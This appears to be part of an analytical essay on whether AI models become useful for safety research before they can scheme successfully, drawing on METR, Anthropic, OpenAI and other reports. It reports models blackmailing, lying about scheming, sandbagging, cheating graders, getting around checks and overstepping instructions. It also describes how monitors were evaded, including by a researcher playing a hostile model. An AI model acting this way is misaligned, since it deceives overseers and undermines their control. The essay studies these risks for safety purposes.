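| o1, December 2024 | Low for autonomy | Solved about 41% of a set of real software problems | Sometimes schemed in Apollo's tests, then nearly always lied about it | Inability: too weak as an agent to cause a catastrophe |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Below AI R&D-4 | Reached one of seven main task bars | Willing to blackmail, but never hid a side task from a monitor that read its reasoning | Inability: its bad behaviour was easy to spot |
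| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Below both research levels | Matched or beat earlier Gemini models on short research tasks | Deceived in some outside tests, passed one of four stealth tests | Inability: too little stealth and situational awareness |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Below AI R&D-4, mainly on staff opinion | Staff had typically reported doubled output with Opus 4.5 | Better than Opus 4.5 at hiding side tasks, about as well behaved | Inclination, plus inability to undermine the tests |
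| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Below automated R&D threshold | Staff estimated about 4 times normal output | Early versions very rarely hid forbidden acts | Inclination and oversight |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Below High | OpenAI reported significantly faster development | Monitors that saw only its actions were unreliable | Inclination and oversight |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Below automated R&D threshold | METR expected it to speed researchers up noticeably | Went unnoticed in 14% to 22% of attempts on one concealment test | Oversight that had improved along with the model |
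| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Below High | Fixed 32 of 41 hard research bugs | Monitors caught nearly all its sabotage but little of its sandbagging | Inclination: better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled September 2026 | None published | OpenAI expected it to need less human help | Worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within scope and reporting honestly | None: OpenAI cancelled the release |
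| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Threshold not triggered | Helped finish software migrations that Anthropic called otherwise infeasible | Better at covert action than earlier Claude models on several tests | Oversight: low scores on new concealment tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High | The ruling itself: help comparable to a mid-career engineer's | Better at evading some monitors, more aware of tests | Inclination, plus extra oversight |

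Attempts to scheme came before useful research ability. OpenAI's o1 tried to scheme when it could not yet reliably rent a cloud computer. Models then quickly became more useful. Anthropic's staff typically estimated that models raised their output to twice its normal level in November 2025, 4 times in April 2026 and 12 times in October. These estimates are probably too high, but the models were clearly helping more.

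Skill at concealment rose less steadily than research ability. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes hid a side task from a monitor that read its reasoning, the later Opus 4 never did, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did again. So even a model that was poor at research could sometimes hide a forbidden act. Whether useful research ability came first depends on how much a model must do undetected before it counts as scheming successfully.

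### What models could get away with in early 2026

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, which studied this across four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models. METR then asked whether the models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

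METR concluded that the models plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The evidence on motive came largely from real incidents and from cheating in METR's own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. "Motive" here therefore mostly means a willingness to break rules to complete a task. That could still lead an agent to start a rogue deployment if it would help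 the agent finish.

METR also tested the oversight by having one of its researchers play a hostile model inside Anthropic for some weeks. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but had planned the attacks in private notes. Monitors that read those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The best models still needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to fool the monitors.

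That conclusion was sound for the models METR studied, but it has weakened since. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve much longer mathematics problems without written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol could two months earlier. Planning to evade a monitor may be harder than solving a mathematics problem, but models can now do much more reasoning that monitors can't read.

### The sweet spot

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in AI development. Models at this stage are capable enough to radically improve people's ability to deal with the alignment problem, if people can get them to use that capability, but they have no realistic way to take power from humanity, given the precautions in place. They could do alignment research, strengthen the world's computer security, forecast which new models will be dangerous, or help rival governments agree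 on limits and check that everyone keeps to them.

Carlsmith's sweet spot includes more dangerous models than the useful-but-safe window does. A model that can slip a backdoor past its reviewers can already scheme successfully, but it may still be in the sweet spot if it can't use that backdoor to take control of the world. The sweet spot also requires more usefulness, since a model that merely saves researchers a lot of time would not qualify. Carlsmith takes people's precautions into account, so better monitoring makes the sweet spot larger. It therefore resembles the weak form of the window claim more than the strong one.

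Carlsmith's argument for using AI in this way involves two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the work of making AI more capable. In the other, safe access to better AI improves safety research, risk assessment and people's ability to hold back, which makes it safe to use still better AI. If AI labour triples the speed of capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, a year brings three years' worth of new abilities but only one year's worth of safety work. Carlsmith thinks this would probably end in disaster if alignment is fairly hard and developers don't hold back a great deal.

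This is a good argument for wanting a sweet spot, but as Carlsmith says, it doesn't show that there is one. Models may already be able to take over by the time they can help enough. Even if there is a sweet spot, developers may pass through it too quickly to use it, or may be unable to get the models to do the useful work.

He also suggests that developers who can slow down only for a limited time should do it in the sweet spot, because AIs could then do a large amount of safety work, whereas in an earlier pause only human researchers could use the time. But he acknowledges that earlier pauses might give companies and governments practice and make later ones easier, and that people have good reason to doubt a promise to race ahead and then stop at the last moment. Events since then support that doubt. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but released a successor seven weeks later.

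In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI would help in small ways to generate ideas, find problems with them and suggest changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time it could double that pace, it could also greatly speed up alignment research.

The first half of this prediction has held up well. Models were helping researchers for more than a year before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and they had not caused a catastrophe by then. The second half is much less certain, because METR measured how fast the models' abilities improved but did not measure the pace of progress in making them safe.

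### Too weak to be dangerous, too weak to matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the hope is mistaken because no AI will be both weak enough to be safe without alignment and strong enough to prevent disaster. Other developers will soon be able to build a dangerous AI, he argues, so a careful developer's AI must be powerful enough to stop that from ending in disaster. To do this, it must be able to find plans that people could not find or fully check, which he thinks would make it dangerous unless somebody had already aligned it. He wants people to stop developing such AI and enhance human intelligence first.

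Christiano thinks AI could reduce the danger through many ordinary contributions, none of which has to be decisive. It could advance alignment research and produce convincing demonstrations of the risk. Well-behaved AI could also take up the work and resources that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. He also expects AI to improve itself through ordinary research and to get better at that research gradually, so he sees no reason why it should become overwhelmingly powerful before it becomes helpful with alignment.

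Christiano's reply better describes how AI has developed. The models in the table gradually became useful for debugging, running experiments and writing code, and METR found that the early-2026 models could not have sustained a large rogue deployment. AI too weak to take over has mattered, if "matter" means speeding up research a great deal.

This doesn't quite contradict Yudkowsky, because a model can write most of a company's code without bringing anyone closer to a method for aligning a much more capable system. Christiano accepts part of this, writing that if people can't solve alignment, it is fair to ask why AI would. He claims only that AI speeds up alignment research as well as capabilities research, so alignment research need not fall behind as AI progress gets faster. The cases can't settle whether this will be enough, because the hard test is aligning a model that none of these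 companies has built yet.

Another problem is how long the window lasts. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, an online review, expects gradual and predictable improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence. It argues that it would be difficult to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people. A plan to use AI against the dangers of later AI depends on stopping there. Using the models in the window can also shorten it, because they help speed up AI development. If development goes twice as fast, a two-year window lasts one year. That year is more useful if AI also doubles the speed of safety research, but only if developers use AI for that research.

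### Whether research and scheming take the same skills

Another objection is that no training could produce a great researcher that is hopeless at scheming. A researcher has to carry out long plans, understand the systems the work runs on and predict how an experiment will turn out. To sabotage that work in secret, a model needs the same kind of planning and knowledge, and has to predict what reviewers will notice. On this view, models should become more dangerous as they become more useful.

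Several cases fit this. GPT-5.3-Codex beat expert practitioners at sabotaging short AI research tasks. When given an impossible target, GPT-5.6 Sol anticipated the checks on its work and found ways around them.

But models have improved more at some skills than others. In its May findings, METR reported that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check, as when rebuilding a program, finding security flaws or making code faster. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling an adversary. One likely reason is that models get clear feedback in training on whether a program works, but much less practice at fooling an alert opponent.

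A model does get some practice at deception, though, because training rewards any cheating the grader doesn't notice. METR found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Training a model to be useful could therefore also train it to fool its graders.

Scheming also requires more reliability than research does. An assistant that solves half its problems is useful if people can easily tell which half, but a model that escapes notice only half the time will probably fail in a long campaign of sabotage. Models should therefore become useful for research some time before they can succeed at such a campaign, even if they already have the underlying skills.

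It helps less against sabotage that looks like ordinary failure. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the danger of "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research, in which a model does slightly worse work across many tasks. No single act would look suspicious, and being caught in one mistake would do the model little harm, because honest models make mistakes too. The model needs only to be able to do a task well and to judge how to do it slightly worse. GPT-6 Astra could already underperform on purpose when told to, and OpenAI's monitors usually missed it.

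The shared-skills argument is therefore strongest for sandbagging and subtle flaws, and weakest for long-running schemes that require a model to outwit people who are looking for them.

### Useful for which kind of research?

Models might also speed up capabilities research long before they help much with safety. Carlsmith calls this uneven capability arrival and considers it one of the main practical threats to his plan.

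Claude's engineering ability developed ahead of its research judgment. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76% of the time, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude model judged the results. Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose.

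Anthropic's best evidence that AI can also do safety research came from an experiment in April 2026. It asked a team of Claude agents whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic scored the result as

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 70%.

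Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and the computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. If the two people worked 40-hour weeks, the agents spent about ten times as many hours, so the result doesn't show that the agents were better researchers hour for hour. But the cost would be small for a company with a backlog of such questions.

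People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The experiment shows that AI can do original safety research when someone has defined how to score the results, which is also when models do best at other research.

Anthropic tested models' research judgment on 129 real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. In 127 other sessions, where the researcher's step had been good, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

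Biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for weapons risks saw similar weaknesses in its judgment. According to Anthropic, the model tended to return to the same design however they prompted it, accepted the user's framing of a problem, and made optimistic plans that it revised only when someone challenged them. Most of these experts used a version without safeguards, which may have made the faults look worse. But an assistant with these faults would be poorly suited to research where nobody knows the right question yet.

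Safety research is hard to judge, which creates two further problems for Carlsmith's plan. If people can't tell good alignment research from bad, they can't train or prompt even an honest model to produce the good kind. And a power-seeking model might do worse work on safety than on capabilities, because successful safety research would make it harder for the model to gain power.

Christiano answers that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. That is true of a proof or a faster program, but less clearly true of a claim that a new model has no hidden goals, because the reviewer has no known correct answer to compare the claim with and the model may be trying to mislead the reviewer.

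Still, a lot of safety work is engineering. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. Models can build monitors, run experiments and search logs without having original ideas about alignment. They have been useful for this work for some time, and may be able to speed it up a great deal. They may only now be becoming useful for the safety research that depends on judgment, when they have already become better at concealment.

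### How the strong form holds up

The strong form of the claim is that models in the window lack the abilities that scheming requires. Google DeepMind made the clearest attempt to defend this in its argument about Gemini 3 Pro, and it was probably right about that model's ability to cause severe harm. The later cases are hard to reconcile with the claim. Mythos 5.1 noticeably speeds up research and sometimes gets forbidden work past a good monitor. GPT-6 Astra fixed most of OpenAI's hard research bugs and could hide deliberate failure from nearly every check OpenAI tried.

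A narrower claim holds, at least for the models METR studied in early 2026, which could be very useful without being able to run a large scheme against a company that was looking for it. This is still valuable, because a company that suspects something can act. But the claim doesn't cover small acts of sabotage, which might do great harm if they affected how the next model is trained or tested.

Anthropic's judgments on Mythos 5.1 seem to reverse the order that the strong form predicts. Anthropic decided that its threshold for misaligned systems, which requires at least a moderate ability to act towards a goal and conceal it, applied to the model, but that its threshold for automated research did not. Until February 2026, Anthropic's written rules had put research ability first, requiring an argument that a model would not commit sabotage only once the model reached AI R&D-4, a level of research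 ability.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two thresholds are set at very different levels. A model can be extremely useful without being able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff. These rulings show that some ability to scheme arrived before full automation, but not that it arrived before models became useful.

Anthropic's reasons for worrying early about sabotage are more informative. In February, it wrote that models would be very unlikely to cause serious harm if they can't reliably do complex technical work and people check their work closely. It considered serious harm "highly plausible" if models routinely do important technical work with little oversight, as senior employees do. The likelihood, it said, would depend on the models' goals and on how well the company monitors them.

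Usefulness can itself make scheming easier, because people give a more reliable model more work and more access, and they check it less. A model could go from failing to succeeding at scheming without getting any better at concealment, simply because its developer came to trust it. This is a serious problem for any version of the claim that useful research ability comes first if it considers only the model's abilities. Developers can also prolong the period when models are useful but can't scheme successfully by limiting what a useful model may do without review, though they then lose some of its usefulness.

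A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly objects that treating ability as a single quantity is an oversimplification. The commenter also points out that the most capable model a company could safely use depends on whether the company does everything right, which no large one does. Carlsmith replies that he deliberately left out such complications for simplicity. The simplification helps explain the idea, but real companies make mistakes. Anthropic, for instance, did not notice at the time that a faulty test setup had connected its models to the open internet. A real company's window may therefore close earlier than an ideal company's.

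### How the weak form holds up

There is much better evidence for the weak form, which is that a useful model would probably be caught scheming or is not inclined to try. Monitors that could see both GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt at sabotage. In the worst incidents in real use, models were trying too hard to finish a task. Neither METR's review nor the developers' own monitoring found a model pursuing power for a hidden purpose of its own.

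Developers now depend more on this form. In the earlier rows of the table, they mostly argued that a model was too weak to succeed. In the 2026 rows, they mostly point to its good behaviour and their monitoring. The change is incomplete, because Anthropic's August safety case still starts from the claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities. But Anthropic defended that claim for Mythos 5.1 partly by noting that its monitor had improved, which is an argument about oversight. When it released Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic had already written that it would need to make faster progress on its safeguards to keep risks low.

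If developers keep advancing AI, Carlsmith expects them to reach a "spicy zone", where AI systems could take power and people depend on them to choose not to. He considers this much scarier than the sweet spot, but thinks AI could still help with safety there if people had made enough progress in shaping its motives. METR's findings put the early-2026 models well short of this zone. But developers have already begun to rely on their models' inclinations, which can change quickly, as they did between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra.

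A model's inclination to scheme is also harder to test than its ability. A model that hides something when told to has shown that it can, even if it knows it is being tested. But good behaviour in a test it recognises is only weak evidence that it isn't inclined to scheme. Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both show more signs of recognising tests than their predecessors did, which makes their good results on inclination less convincing at a time when developers need those results more.

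METR avoided much of this problem in its May assessment by giving little weight to tests of models' inclinations and artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on incidents in real work, on what training rewards, and on the absence of worse behaviour. This approach is better because a model can't distort the evidence by recognising a test when it is doing real work. But people have to notice the incidents, which is harder if the model hides them.

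A clean record is weaker evidence against scheming when the tests are less likely to expose it. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is inclined to scheme, and its developer watches it for several months and reports finding nothing. If the developer's tests and monitors had a 90% chance of exposing a scheming model, the report lowers the probability to about 1%. If they had only a 20% chance, the same report lowers it to about 8%.
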